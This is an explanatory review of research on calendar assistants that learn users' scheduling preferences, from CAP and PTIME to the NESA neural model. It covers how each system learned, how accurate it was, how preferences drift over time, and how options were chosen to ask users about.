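# What Calendar-Assistant Research Teaches About Learning and Acting on a User's Preferences

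## What were calendar assistants meant to do, and who built them?

A calendar assistant is software that helps one person arrange meetings. It may suggest times, answer invitations, negotiate with other people or their software, or change the calendar itself. Between 1991 and about 2011, researchers at American universities and laboratories built a series of these assistants. Most of these researchers wanted software that, unlike ordinary calendar programs, would learn how its user liked to schedule and apply that knowledge without being told each time. People now have the same goal for assistants that run on large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots.

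The request "set up a meeting with Joe next week" names a person and a week but leaves open the day, the hour, the length and the place. If the week is already full, the request doesn't specify which existing meeting may move, or whether the user would rather lose a lunch break than move anything. Somebody also has to decide whom to tell. A colleague of ten years could fill in most of these details without asking, but a newly installed program has no information about the user to work from.

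*Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant* (2005), by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, describes PTIME (Personalized Time Manager), an assistant under development at SRI International, a research institute in California. The paper includes an imagined exchange that shows how much a scheduling request can leave unspecified. A user named Helen asks for a group meeting early next week. The request conflicts with her workload and other meetings, so the assistant offers four options: Monday at ten without Bob, Tuesday at four overlapping a seminar, Monday at ten with a warning about her report deadline, or Tuesday at eleven if she moves a meeting with her boss. Helen says she doesn't mind some overlap and asks for more options like the seminar one. She settles on Tuesday at 9:30, when Bob may have to leave early.

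Each of those options gives up something different, and Helen didn't say in her request which loss she would mind least. She mentions her tolerance for overlapping meetings only after seeing the list, and she may well never have put it into words before. *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences*, from Carnegie Mellon University, treats such trade-offs as normal. A person wants a good time and place but also wants to leave existing meetings alone, and the assistant's job is to predict which action the person will pick as the best compromise.

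The assistant therefore needs a working version of the user's delegated preferences, meaning a person's wishes as applied by someone or something deciding on that person's behalf. That version can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong within a few months.

### The secretary as model

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, modelled the relationship between user and software on that between a manager and a personal secretary. A new secretary knows generally how meetings work, but at first the manager does most of the scheduling. The secretary watches, learns the manager's habits, makes suggestions and hears which ones were wrong. As the suggestions come to match what the manager would have done, the manager hands over more of the decisions.

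Their software was to follow the same course, at a pace set by the user, who could choose to delegate nothing. Kozierok and Maes thought users would more likely delegate some of the work. The software might answer an invitation without the user checking the reply only if the meeting was some way off and its confidence was high, and it could report afterwards on what it had done alone. The user still handled personal appointments and meetings outside the system.

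The two rival approaches were to have a specialist program each user's habits into the software or to have users write the rules themselves. Learning by observation promised less work for both specialists and users. Because the software's abilities would grow slowly, users would also have time to learn how it made decisions and judge how far to rely on it. The program could help by citing similar past meetings to explain a suggestion. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) extended the case from meetings to email and argued that learning agents would cost less and that users would accept them more readily.

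Other groups also compared their software to human helpers. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted a scheduling program to behave like a courteous butler, who occasionally offers a useful suggestion, notices when the master is too busy to reply, and withdraws. *A Demonstration of the Radar Personal Assistant* (Faulring, Myers and colleagues, 2008) describes a software agent that acts like a trusted human assistant.

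The comparison with a secretary is a good guide to how a handover might go, but it slightly overstates what the software can know. A secretary hears things that no calendar records, such as which two people have fallen out, or that everyone is expected at the "optional" Thursday review. A program that learns from calendar entries has to infer the reasons from the decisions. In one of the earliest systems, the user was a secretary who managed a professor's calendar, so the software learned the professor's preferences as the secretary interpreted them.

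### Some terms

A hard constraint is a condition that a schedule must meet. If Joe is on a plane all Tuesday, no Tuesday slot will do. A soft constraint is a preference that the user will give up only reluctantly, such as keeping Monday mornings free.

The same wish can be hard for one person and soft for another. Berry and colleagues give the example of a meeting with Bob that should end before a seminar starts. Write E for the time the meeting ends and S for the time the seminar starts, and the constraint is

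E − S ≤ 0.

If the constraint is hard, a slot that overruns by one minute is ruled out. If it is soft, the slot remains available but loses value as the overrun grows, steeply for one user and gently for another. PTIME's designers represented each soft constraint as a curve whose shape showed how much, and in what way, the constraint could be relaxed, and whose height showed how much it mattered. A user who strongly opposes Monday mornings but later decides that getting the right room matters more has lowered one curve and raised another. Scheduling becomes a search for the slot that sacrifices the least of what the user wants, and learning the user's preferences largely means learning these curves.

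An assistant can learn a user's preferences passively, by inferring them from what the user does in ordinary use. If a user keeps declining Friday afternoon invitations, the software can infer that they prefer not to meet then. It can also use elicitation, which means asking the user to state preferences or compare options. Elicitation works on the first day, before there is any behavior to observe. In *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues used it to fill in a starting model for requests that no available slot could fully satisfy.

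Active learning is a form of asking in which the software chooses its questions or options to learn the most from the answers. The list that Helen saw was partly meant to do this. PTIME's designers wanted a set of options to contain the best one, offer real alternatives, and help the system learn from the user's choice. Users could also give PTIME direct instructions, such as ruling out meetings just before lunch.

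Mixed initiative is a design in which the user and the software can each start, take over or refine a task. In the 1990s, some researchers wanted agents to act for users, while others thought the effort was better spent on "direct manipulation", meaning screens and tools that let people do things quickly for themselves. Horvitz argued for combining the two approaches through mixed initiative. His program could offer to make an appointment, or the user could request one by clicking an icon. In both cases, the program drafted the appointment and the user corrected it. If an email was too vague for the program to work out a day and time, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

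In a system with adjustable autonomy, the share of decisions the software makes without asking the user can change with the situation. PTIME broke scheduling down into a procedure with marked decision points, such as choosing among candidate slots. At each point the software could decide, ask the user, postpone the decision or do something else. The designers expected users to let the software decide more often as their confidence in it grew. They also expected it to learn when a decision still needed the user.

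The older papers use "agent" for almost any program that acts on a user's behalf. This report uses "personal agent" in the narrower, present-day sense of an assistant that runs on a large language model and can act through the user's email, calendar and other accounts. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, an unsigned introductory guide, adds that such an agent organises its choices around one person's continuing work, so it might prepare a meeting and also keep track of a scheduling decision the user has not yet made. That is a much wider role than the older assistants had. The MIT software, for example, described every situation with thirty-two details that its programmers had fixed in advance.

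### The projects and their paymasters

CAP, at Carnegie Mellon, was the first of these systems in routine use. From June 1991 a secretary there used it to manage a faculty member's meeting calendar. CAP was a "learning apprentice", an interactive assistant that learns continually from its user. It tried to predict details such as a meeting's place, length and day of the week.

The MIT Media Lab's learning agent followed in 1992 and 1993. It predicted how its user would respond to an invitation, and it could exchange messages with other people's agents to find a time that suited a group. Funding came from a National Science Foundation fellowship for Kozierok, two MIT laboratories, and a grant from Apple. Apple was one of several computer makers that had recently produced promotional videos of imaginary software assistants. Kozierok and Maes wrote that the techniques of the time fell well short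 of what the videos showed.

Microsoft funded its own project, LookOut, which Horvitz described in 1999. LookOut worked inside Outlook, the company's email and calendar program. It read the message the user had just opened and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking. Around 2000, a group at the University of Southern California launched Electric Elves, which gave members of a research team software proxies that could reschedule meetings for them. The members were not always satisfied with the results.

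Funding grew in July 2003, when DARPA (2003), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called PAL (Perceptive Assistant that Learns). Carnegie Mellon received $7 million for the first phase of a five-year contract, and SRI received $22 million to share with twenty subcontractors. Carnegie Mellon's project, RADAR, was meant to help busy managers with email, meeting plans, office space, websites and quarterly reports. Its calendar agent was CMRadar.

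SRI's project was CALO, the Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes, though later accounts call it the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. The name plays on a Latin word that DARPA translated as "soldier's assistant". PTIME was CALO's calendar component, and other components managed tasks, organised information and followed what happened in meetings. *Artificial intelligence*, SRI's page on its own history, describes CALO as a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions.

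DARPA funded the work to get software that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain itself and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations. It expected the results to matter far beyond office assistants. In its announcement, DARPA listed resistance to security attacks and cheaper software maintenance among the hoped-for benefits. The intended users were decision-makers, including military ones, who had many tasks running at once and faced frequent surprises. An office calendar was a convenient place to test such software.

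CALO's best-known descendant is Siri. SRI set up a company of that name in 2007 to bring the technology to consumers, and it raised $24 million in two rounds of financing. Apple bought the company in April 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, according to SRI's *Siri*, which also credits joint work with EPFL, the Swiss technical university. *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* (Yorke-Smith, 2012) describes the scheduling assistant as part of CALO and Siri as a spin-out of the project. Both accounts connect Siri with CALO as a whole, so they don't support calling Siri a successor to PTIME. Tempo AI, another company on SRI's list of CALO-related spin-offs, was closer to PTIME in purpose because it made a smart calendar for the iPhone.

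The real people whose calendars these systems handled were mostly researchers and their secretaries, but some users were simulated. Kozierok and Maes tested their agent on a simulated professor, her director and six students, most of them based on real people. The researchers fixed these users' preferences in advance, and simulating them made it possible to run through several months of meetings in a short time. In the PAL programme, DARPA had the researchers use the software themselves during development, to check that it met needs such as privacy, security and trust.

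Using one's own software is a more serious test than simulation, because the program's mistakes affect real meetings, but it is still a lenient test. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning* gives RADAR's goal as learning technology that works "in the wild", with no expert on hand to tune it, and a building full of machine-learning researchers is very different from that setting. People who build a system also tend to understand its mistakes and forgive them. It is harder to infer how a hospital administrator or a sales manager would have responded to it.

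### Why calendars?

Calendars are well suited to studying how programs can learn from a user. Busy people make scheduling choices every week, often several in a day, and each choice leaves a record with the day, time, length and participants in separate fields, so much of the labelling that machine learning needs takes no extra work. LookOut started with about a thousand messages that its developers had sorted into relevant and irrelevant, but after that it could add examples by monitoring what the user did. If the user opened the calendar soon enough after reading a message, the program saved the message as one that called for scheduling.

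Mistakes also do little harm, at least early on. A user who dislikes a suggested time can type in another before anyone else sees it, and the assistant can learn from the correction. Even a wrong guess could save some effort. Horvitz pointed out that when LookOut misread an email, it still tended to leave the user at roughly the right place in the calendar.

A bad guess about one person's preferences can do more harm once an invitation goes out, because it can rearrange the day of five other people. Berry and colleagues distinguish closed scheduling systems, which impose one mechanism and one global calendar on everybody, from open ones, in which people keep their own calendars and manage them as they please. Closed systems are easier to build because the software has everyone's availability. But most people have to meet others from outside any such system, so PTIME's designers chose the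 open setting. In that setting, an invitee may have no assistant, may prefer not to share a calendar, or may have decided to skip the meeting without wanting to say so.

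## How well could an assistant learn by watching its user?

The best evidence on passive learning from a real calendar comes from Carnegie Mellon's CAP. Its developers released their records, so other researchers could try rival methods on the same meetings. According to the project's own paper, *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994), CAP got about half of its suggestions right, twice as many as a crude default but far too few for the program to fill in a calendar unsupervised.

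### How CAP turned meetings into rules

To enter a meeting, the user told CAP the type of event and who would attend. CAP added stored facts about the attendees, such as their department, their position and whether they belonged to the professor's research group. It then suggested a length, a place, a day of the week and a start time. The user could accept each suggestion or type something else.

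Each finished calendar entry became a training example. *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997) reproduces one, for a meeting in room DH4301c, not at lunchtime, with one computer science faculty member from outside the user's group. The part of CAP that learned places used the other details to predict the room.

Every night CAP built decision trees from the latest 180 meetings. A decision tree is a series of questions about a meeting, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The program chose its questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about the thing to predict. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

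H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of past meetings that had the i-th value. Suppose that eight of sixteen past meetings lasted half an hour and eight lasted an hour. The entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Now ask whether there was only one attendee, and suppose this splits the meetings into two groups of eight. In the first group seven meetings lasted half an hour, and in the second seven lasted an hour. Each group has an entropy of 0.54 bits, so the question has gained 0.46. A question that left both groups evenly mixed would have gained nothing.

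Each path through the tree is an if-then rule. In the invented example, one path gives the rule "if there is a single attendee, then 30 minutes", which was right seven times out of eight. CAP pruned such rules to simplify them, merged them with the rules it had kept from earlier nights, and sorted them all by past performance. It updated each rule's record after later meetings. If the example rule then got three of the next five meetings right, its record would be ten out of thirteen, and a rule with a better record could rank above it. The MIT agent of the same period compared each new situation with stored past ones instead of using rules.

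*Personal learning apprentices* (Mitchell, 1991) reported that CAP's learned rules performed about as well as handwritten ones, the more laborious alternative. That was the right comparison, but it covered only two details of meetings and came from a prototype used by one secretary.

No one had to write the user's rules for CAP, but an expert still had to set up the process that chose which attributes the rules could use. *Greedy attribute selection* (Caruana and Freitag, 1994) found that decision trees did poorly on two of the calendar tasks when given every available attribute. With many attributes and few meetings, some attributes will line up with the outcomes by chance, and the tree will use them. Searching for a good subset of attributes improved the results substantially. CAP therefore used 12 attributes to predict a meeting's place, 11 for its length, 15 for its start time and 16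 for its day.

### Right about half the time

Mitchell and colleagues tested CAP on the calendars of two faculty members. Averaged over both people and all four details, its suggestions matched the final entry 47% of the time, while always suggesting the most common value would have matched 24%. CAP did best on one user's meeting lengths, at 69%, and worst on the same user's start times, at 31%. This gap isn't surprising, because most meetings last half an hour or an hour, but they can start at any of a dozen or more times, depending on what else is in the calendar that day.

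These scores are for one detail at a time, but a user scheduling a meeting needs both the day and the time. CAP's start-time learner took the day as given. On Tom Mitchell's calendar, which Blum later used for comparison, CAP got the day right for 50% of meetings and the start time right for 34%. If the errors were unrelated, it would have got both right for about one meeting in six. The true share could differ somewhat, since regular meetings are probably easy to predict on both counts.

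CAP could also hold back a suggestion when the rule behind it had a weak record. For the user whom Mitchell and colleagues call A, raising the bar in this way lifted accuracy from 52% to 79%, while coverage, the share of decisions for which CAP offered anything at all, fell from 99% to 32%. Per hundred meetings, that works out like this:

| | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | No suggestion |
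|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest almost always | 51 | 48 | 1 |
| Suggest only when confident | 25 | 7 | 68 |

The stricter setting removed 41 wrong suggestions but also 26 right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much trouble a wrong suggestion causes. On CAP's entry form, typing over a bad default took little more effort than filling in a blank, so a user might reasonably have preferred to see every guess. A wrong guess matters more when nobody checks it, as was the case when Electric Elves reused CAP's approach in software that could act alone.

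In one test, a single rule for predicting where meetings would be held was 95% accurate on the 33% of meetings it covered. For every hundred meetings, that is about 31 right and fewer than two wrong. Some parts of a professor's calendar were evidently regular enough to predict almost perfectly, and the 47% average combines them with parts where CAP's predictions were mostly guesses. I would be wary of expecting many rules like this one, since it is a single favourable case.

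### What counted as a mistake

A suggestion from CAP counted as correct only if it exactly matched the user's final entry. If Tuesday at ten and Tuesday at eleven suited a user equally well and the user entered ten, a suggestion of eleven counted as wrong, even though the user might have accepted it. When people pick more or less at random among k equally good slots, no program can match their choices more than 1/k of the time, however well it understands them. A 31% score on start times could therefore be close to the best possible score or far below it. The records don't show which, because they contain only the slot that the user chose.

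CAP also lacked data on some causes of a user's choices, such as which rooms were free. When the usual room was taken and the meeting moved next door, CAP recorded an error and gained a misleading example, because the entry looked just like a preference for that room.

A different bias probably made CAP's results look better than they were. Its suggestions appeared on the form as defaults, and a busy user may accept a default that is merely good enough. The program then counts the suggestion as a success and learns from the entry as though the user had chosen it unprompted.

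Lin and Hsu, in *Hierarchical Concept Learning for Personal Calendar Agents*, object to learning preferences from scheduled times, because a scheduled time is a compromise with other people and with resources such as rooms. Someone who gives way to a colleague this week may still have the same preferences next week. A program that watches the calendar may also mistake coincidence for preference. If a user who likes to meet John in the afternoon happens to meet him on several Wednesday afternoons, the program may wrongly conclude that Wednesday matters.

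Lin and Hsu's own program learned from the scheduling wishes that users stated when they delegated a task, and used the calendar as a check. If a user claimed to dislike a time but kept booking it, the program could suggest dropping the stated wish. It predicted preferences on held-out examples with 90% to 99% accuracy, but these figures aren't comparable with CAP's because Lin and Hsu generated the examples semi-automatically from two users' stated criteria, with some random noise added. The program therefore had a consistent pattern to find. Their objection is more convincing than their experiment, and it means that a program needs some way to tell a free choice from a forced one, though it doesn't rule out passive learning.

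Calendars can also be a poor record of what people do. *Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars* describes a two-month study of a seven-person group in which people attended only 52% of 381 calendar entries. That study concerns shared calendars in general, and the meetings that a secretary arranged through CAP were probably firmer commitments. Still, a program that treats every entry as evidence of what the user wants will learn from many reminders and tentative plans.

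### When the semester changes

CAP's accuracy dropped at semester boundaries. Teaching hours and seminar days changed, so rules that had worked in November were wrong in January. This is preference drift, a change over time in what a user wants that makes earlier examples misleading. At a university, much of the drift comes from timetable changes rather than changes in the user's own tastes, but both affect the program in the same way.

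Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that a program has to learn faster than its user's preferences change. CAP needed one to two months to learn, and a semester lasted about four, so it had some useful time left before the preferences changed again. A user whose habits changed every six weeks would have got very little from it.

CAP dropped old examples by learning only from the latest 180 meetings. Mitchell's calendar supplied 1,685 meetings over two years, or about 16 a week, so the window held roughly eleven weeks. Five weeks into a new semester, more than half of the examples still came from the old one. A shorter window would have adapted sooner but left fewer examples for each rule, and the developers settled on 180 by trial. Any single window also discards rare events along with outdated ones, so a meeting that happens twice a year is gone from the examples long before it happens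 again.

### Better algorithms on the same meetings

Blum ran two other learning methods on the released data, which consisted of Mitchell's 1,685 meetings and 554 from a second user. Both methods combine many very simple predictors by a weighted vote.

The first, called Weighted-Majority, has one predictor for each pair of attributes, such as the type of event and the position of the attendees. For a meeting with a graduate student, the predictor for that pair looks up the last five meetings with graduate students and predicts their most common outcome. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1 and loses half its weight whenever it is wrong.

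Winnow, the second method, uses more specialized predictors, one for each pair of values, so the predictor for "meeting" and "graduate student" doesn't vote when the event is a seminar. A wrong prediction again halves a predictor's weight. A correct one multiplies it by 3/2, but only if the overall vote was wrong. Accuracy fell when Blum increased the weight of every correct predictor, even when the overall vote was right.

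The table gives the percentage of exact matches for CAP and for Winnow, using the same attributes.

| | CAP, Mitchell | Winnow, Mitchell | CAP, second user | Winnow, second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 64 | 75 | 33 | 71 |
| Length | 63 | 71 | 69 | 73 |
| Start time | 34 | 51 | 32 | 58 |
| Day of week | 50 | 57 | 37 | 47 |
| Average | 53 | 63 | 43 | 62 |

Weighted-Majority landed in between for Mitchell, at 57%, and close to Winnow for the second user, at 58%.

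Part of Winnow's lead over CAP came from timing. CAP learned only overnight, while Winnow could use a meeting entered at nine to predict one entered at ten. When Blum reran Winnow with only overnight updates, its average accuracy fell to 59% on Mitchell's calendar and 56% on the other. Those averages were still 6 and 13 points above CAP's, so the method itself accounts for more than half of the gain on both calendars. The gain from timing is also a real advantage, since Winnow is fast enough to update immediately and CAP's method was too slow.

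Winnow was also better at choosing when to make a suggestion. When each system suggested lengths for only half of Mitchell's meetings, Winnow was right 86% of the time and CAP about 70%. Per hundred meetings, that is 7 wrong suggestions from Winnow and about 15 from CAP.

Extra attributes, which had hurt the decision trees, did Winnow no harm. With 34 attributes in place of CAP's hand-picked dozen or so, its averages edged up to 65% and 63%. Blum's theoretical analysis helps to explain this. Suppose that r rules, each with two conditions, are never wrong and between them cover every meeting, and that at most n predictors apply to any one meeting. Winnow will then make no more than

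2r log₃⸝₂(3n)

mistakes, where the logarithm has base 3/2, however long the calendar runs. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs and 34 attributes form 561, so n grows more than eightfold, but the limit on mistakes rises by only about 40%. No real calendar has rules that are never wrong, so this isn't a guarantee for actual users. Blum argues that an occasional exception adds only a few mistakes to the total.

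The two methods also handle drift differently from CAP, because each predictor keeps its own last few cases. If the AI seminar moves from Monday to Friday, its predictor switches after three mistakes, once Fridays make up most of its last five cases. The predictor for a twice-yearly meeting keeps its last few cases however old they are. CAP used a single window, which was too long for the seminar and too short for the rare meeting.

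Blum noticed that the same attributes apparently stayed important through the drift, while their implications changed. A seminar's name, for example, is a good guide to its time in every semester, though the time may be new. Discarding weak predictors early in the run barely reduced Weighted-Majority's accuracy. With a fairly cautious cutoff, it correctly predicted the day of Mitchell's meetings 55.4% of the time, against 55.8% with no discarding. If different attributes had become important each semester, early discarding should have reduced accuracy more.

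Even so, Winnow's accuracy in predicting places dipped at semester boundaries, as CAP's had. A program that learns only from calendar entries can't adjust to a new timetable until somebody has entered some of it. Start times and days also remained hard to predict, with accuracy of 47% to 58%. Blum's scoring was as strict as CAP's, so a prediction still counted as wrong when the user would have found that slot equally acceptable.

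Later work at other institutions tried to make the learned patterns easier to inspect. In *Closed Pattern Mining for the Discovery of User Preferences*, Krzywicki and Wobcke (2008) looked for combinations of details that recur in past appointments, and compared this method with decision trees on 16 months of one user's real calendar. A pattern is "closed" if adding any further detail would exclude some of the appointments that support it. Keeping only closed patterns stops the program from storing many versions of the same habit. In *An adaptive calendar assistant using pattern mining for user preference modelling*, Krzywicki, Wobcke and Wong (2010) built the method into SmartCal, which could start from whichever details the user typed first and let users view and edit the patterns. Four people tried it for four weeks, created appointments more efficiently and liked the suggestions. Four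 weeks is too short for preferences to drift much, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the program adapts.

### Telling free choices from forced ones

*Learning user preferences in distributed calendar scheduling* (Oh and Smith, 2004) addressed the difficulty that Lin and Hsu had raised. Its learner for CMRadar also watched the user without asking questions, but it weighted each observation by how freely the user had probably chosen.

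*Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences* sets out the method. For each time of day t, the program keeps three running totals: P(t) for times the user proposed, C(t) for times of confirmed meetings, and R(t) for times the user refused although they were free. A proposal or a confirmed meeting adds 1 minus the share of the calendar that is already full. Proposing ten o'clock in a week that is 10% full therefore adds 0.9, while proposing it in a week that is 80% full adds only 0.2, because the user may have had nothing better left. A refusal always adds 1. The program then computes

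score(t) = w₁P(t) + w₂C(t) − w₃R(t)

and smooths the scores across neighbouring times, on the assumption that someone who likes ten o'clock won't hate half past ten.

The program also uses rank, on the assumption that people give way to their superiors, so a time agreed with someone junior is better evidence of the user's own wishes than a time agreed with the boss. Before adding up the totals, it averages the confirmed meetings, taking into account the initiator's rank relative to the user's.

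To test this, Oh and Smith simulated a four-person organisation in which software agents with fixed preferences arranged meetings with one another. They scheduled a new series of meetings three times, once each with an agent's true preferences, the learned preferences and random ones, and scored each calendar by averaging the agent's true preference values over the scheduled meetings. The learned preferences scored significantly higher than the random ones and came within 0.04 of the true ones, at 95% confidence.

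So the weighting can recover preferences from a record full of compromises, provided that people compromise in the way the program assumes. They did in the simulation, where every agent followed the same negotiating strategy and the program had access to both that strategy and everyone's rank. With a real manager who goes out of their way to suit a new junior colleague, the program would infer the wrong preferences.

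A second experiment, in *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences*, looked at bumping, which means moving an existing meeting to make room for a new one. The program treated each decision as a set of comparisons showing that the user would rather move the chosen meeting than any of the others. PTIME's learner also used pairwise comparisons, but got them from lists of options it had shown the user. After 10 to 15 decisions by a simulated user, the best methods picked exactly the same meeting as the user more than 90% of the time. Decision trees, the type of method CAP used, did noticeably worse.

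This experiment gave the program partial credit for near-equal choices, where the meeting it picked and the user's own choice differed in probability by less than 0.1. Counting those cases took the best scores above 95%, so about half of the apparent mistakes were reasonable picks. We can't apply that proportion to CAP, because calculating it requires the user's true preferences, which are known only for a simulated user.

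The simulated user was also unusually easy to learn. It weighed a few features the same way every time, and the program started with the value the user placed on each feature on its own. A person who bumps one meeting a fortnight would take five to seven months to make the ten to fifteen decisions the program needed. By the standard Mitchell and colleagues set, that is too slow for a four-month semester.

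### Half a million events

All of these systems depended on structured descriptions of meetings, with fields for the type of event or the attendees' rank. Ordinary online calendars mostly have only a hastily typed title. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling*, trained a neural network called NESA to work directly from such calendars. They had 593,207 events from 859 users, which Konolabs, a scheduling software company, collected from Google Calendar between April 2015 and March 2018.

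NESA processes an event's title as both words and characters, which helps with abbreviations and with misspellings such as "Metting". It combines the title with the event's length and a set of numbers, learned in training, that represents the user. It also lays out the user's week as a grid of 7 days by 24 hours and extracts patterns from the events already there. It then outputs a probability for each of the 168 hours.

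NESA's first choice was the right hour 6.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the best of the simpler methods and 3.5% for a version of CAP's approach with a thousand decision trees. The right hour was among NESA's top five choices 21.6% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the best simpler method and 14.8% for the decision trees.

NESA's 6% is far below CAP's 47%, but the tasks were very different. A random guess among 168 hours is right 0.6% of the time, so NESA did ten times better than chance. CAP suggested the day and the time separately, and the rough figure for getting both right on Mitchell's calendar was 17%. CAP also had attributes that Kim and colleagues' data lacked, such as the attendees' positions, and its user was a professor whose weeks followed a timetable. The CAP-like method in the 2018 comparison lacked those attributes, so its 3.5% doesn't show how well CAP performed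 in its own setting.

NESA's only calendar context was the events already entered for the same week. It was trained without direct access to the previous week's calendar, which CAP's users would have relied on and where a standing Thursday meeting would have been obvious. Kim and colleagues note that the method could take in several weeks, and for recurring meetings that might well help more than improving the network.

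The most informative results on passive learning come from removing parts of NESA one at a time. Its scores fell by 24% on average across four measures without the view of the week, but by less than 5% without the numbers representing the individual user. Most of its skill therefore seems to come from patterns that hold for nearly everyone, such as that dinners happen in the evening and that an hour already booked isn't available. The comparison understates personal learning a little, because a person's existing events also reflect their habits.

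That general knowledge was useful with people NESA had not seen in training. Kim and colleagues tested NESA on 1,354 events with two or more attendees, adding up the probabilities for each person. Of the 260 people involved, 217 had not appeared in the training data. NESA's first choice was right 9.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the decision trees and less than 0.5% for two of the other methods.

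Kim and colleagues gave some credit for near misses, using a score that rises as the predicted slot gets closer to the real one. NESA scored 0.288, only slightly above the best simpler method at 0.273. But the measure counts a shift of one day the same as a shift of one hour, which few people with a full calendar would accept, and a slot two hours away may suit the user or may clash with the school run. The test used past events, so no user saw NESA's top five choices or could accept one that differed from the original entry.

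## Did asking users about their preferences work better?

Asking users gave assistants more to learn from than a calendar did, but it is much less clear that it gave them a better picture of a real person's preferences. The learning in SRI's PTIME, the best-documented attempt, worked with simulated users. In tests with people, however, its developers couldn't show that the preferences users stated at the outset were any better than random ones.

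One reason to ask users about their preferences is that a calendar shows only the slots they took. PTIME's users chose from a list, so the program also had a record of the options they passed over.

### Learning from a choice

A PTIME user typed a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". The program translated it into soft constraints, searched for schedules that came close to meeting them, and displayed a ranked list. Because the program also considered moving existing meetings, each option was a whole schedule, not just a time. The list typically had ten options (Yorke-Smith, 2018, *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*). When the user picked one, the program adjusted how it would rank options for later requests. A user who liked none of them could change the request and try again.

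The first version of PTIME scored a schedule by adding up weighted features, such as the day, the start time and how badly the schedule broke up the user's free time. Write φ(x) for the features of schedule x and w for the weights. The score w · φ(x) is each feature times its weight, added together. When the user picks schedule c and passes over schedule r, the program has evidence that

w · φ(c) > w · φ(r).

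One choice from a list of ten gives nine such inequalities, where CAP got a single example from each meeting.

PTIME found the weights with a support vector machine. For ranking, this method looks for the smallest weights that still keep every chosen schedule ahead of its rivals by a fixed margin. People's choices are seldom perfectly consistent, so the standard version lets some comparisons fall short, at a cost. It minimises

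½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · (φ(cᵢ) − φ(rᵢ)) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where ξᵢ is the shortfall on comparison i, and C sets how heavily shortfalls count.

An invented example shows how a program can learn the wrong preference from one choice and correct it after another. The first feature is 1 for a morning meeting, and the second is 1 for a meeting next to another one, which keeps the user's free time together. The user picks an isolated morning meeting (1, 0) over an afternoon meeting next to another (0, 1). The smallest weights that fit this choice with no shortfall are 0.5 and −0.5. The program now marks schedules down for keeping free time together, although the user may just prefer mornings. If the user next chooses between two morning meetings and picks the one that keeps free time together, the weights become 2 and 1, and the program favors schedules that do so.

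### Which options should the list contain?

The second choice in that example was useful because of how the two options differed. The program would have learned nothing about afternoons from a list of ten Tuesday mornings. In active learning, the program picks options that will help it learn the most, but these may not be the most helpful ones for the user.

In 2005, PTIME's developers used a simulated user to compare several ways of picking the options. The program learned preferences under various conditions, and the strategies struck different balances between teaching the program and helping the user immediately. A list of only the program's current best guesses could easily fail at both with a real user. If 9:00 on Tuesday scores highest, 9:30 will usually score nearly as well, so the list may fill up with near-identical options such as 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00. A simulated user can rank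 these easily, but a person who doesn't care which it is may pick one anyway, and the program then learns a preference that the person doesn't have.

PTIME mixed highly rated schedules with others that differed more from one another. Berry and colleagues wanted this mixture because the program's estimate of the user's preferences would generally be somewhat wrong. If it wrongly gave afternoons a low score, a list of top-scoring options would never include the afternoon slot that could reveal the mistake. But each exploratory option takes a place that a more promising one could have had.

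In 2007 Julie Weber and Martha Pollack, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, approached the same problem with a program that switched strategy between requests, depending on the entropy of the available schedules. If eight possible schedules are spread evenly over four half-days, their entropy by half-day is 2 bits. If all eight fall on Tuesday morning, it is zero. When entropy was high, the program showed very different options, so that the user's choice would reveal a broad preference, such as mornings over afternoons. When it was low, the program used the choice to refine smaller distinctions. In their experiments, this balanced learning speed and user satisfaction better than fixed strategies did. It can't help much when only Tuesday morning is free, because all the options are then nearly identical.

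### Pointing out mistakes

An earlier experiment suggests how long learning from feedback might take. Weber and Pollack (2005), in *Simulating Users to Support the Design of Activity Management Systems*, had a program accept or reject meeting requests on behalf of a simulated user and learn from feedback at the end of each day. The user had preferences about times of the week, how closely meetings should cluster, and time to prepare. The program accepted a request only if it passed a test for each. If the request passed but clashed with an existing meeting, the program asked what to do.

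In two separate runs, 20 simulated users each received 20 random requests a day. In one run, the users told the program only how many of the day's decisions were right. In the other, they pointed out which ones were wrong.

Pointing out the mistakes worked better throughout. In under 30 days the program was getting no more than a quarter of its decisions wrong, though matching the user's preferences exactly took about 500 days. With scores alone, the average number of daily mistakes didn't reach zero until about day 3,000.

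At 20 requests a day, the 30 simulated days amount to 600 requests. The professor's calendar that CAP learned from gained about 16 meetings a week, and at that rate 600 would take nearly nine months. A manager who turns down a lot of invitations would reach 600 requests sooner, but the simulated month still provides far more evidence than most people's calendars would in a month.

The program learned most when the user restored a meeting it had wrongly rejected, because it could look up which tests the meeting had failed and relax them. When the user deleted a meeting the program had accepted, any of the three tests might have been too lax. The program could not tell which, so it made random changes. Learning from wrongly rejected meetings only works if the user can see what the program rejected. Weber and Pollack also assumed that cancelling an accepted meeting did essentially no harm and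 that a rejected one could always be restored later, but in an office the other person may have filled the slot by then.

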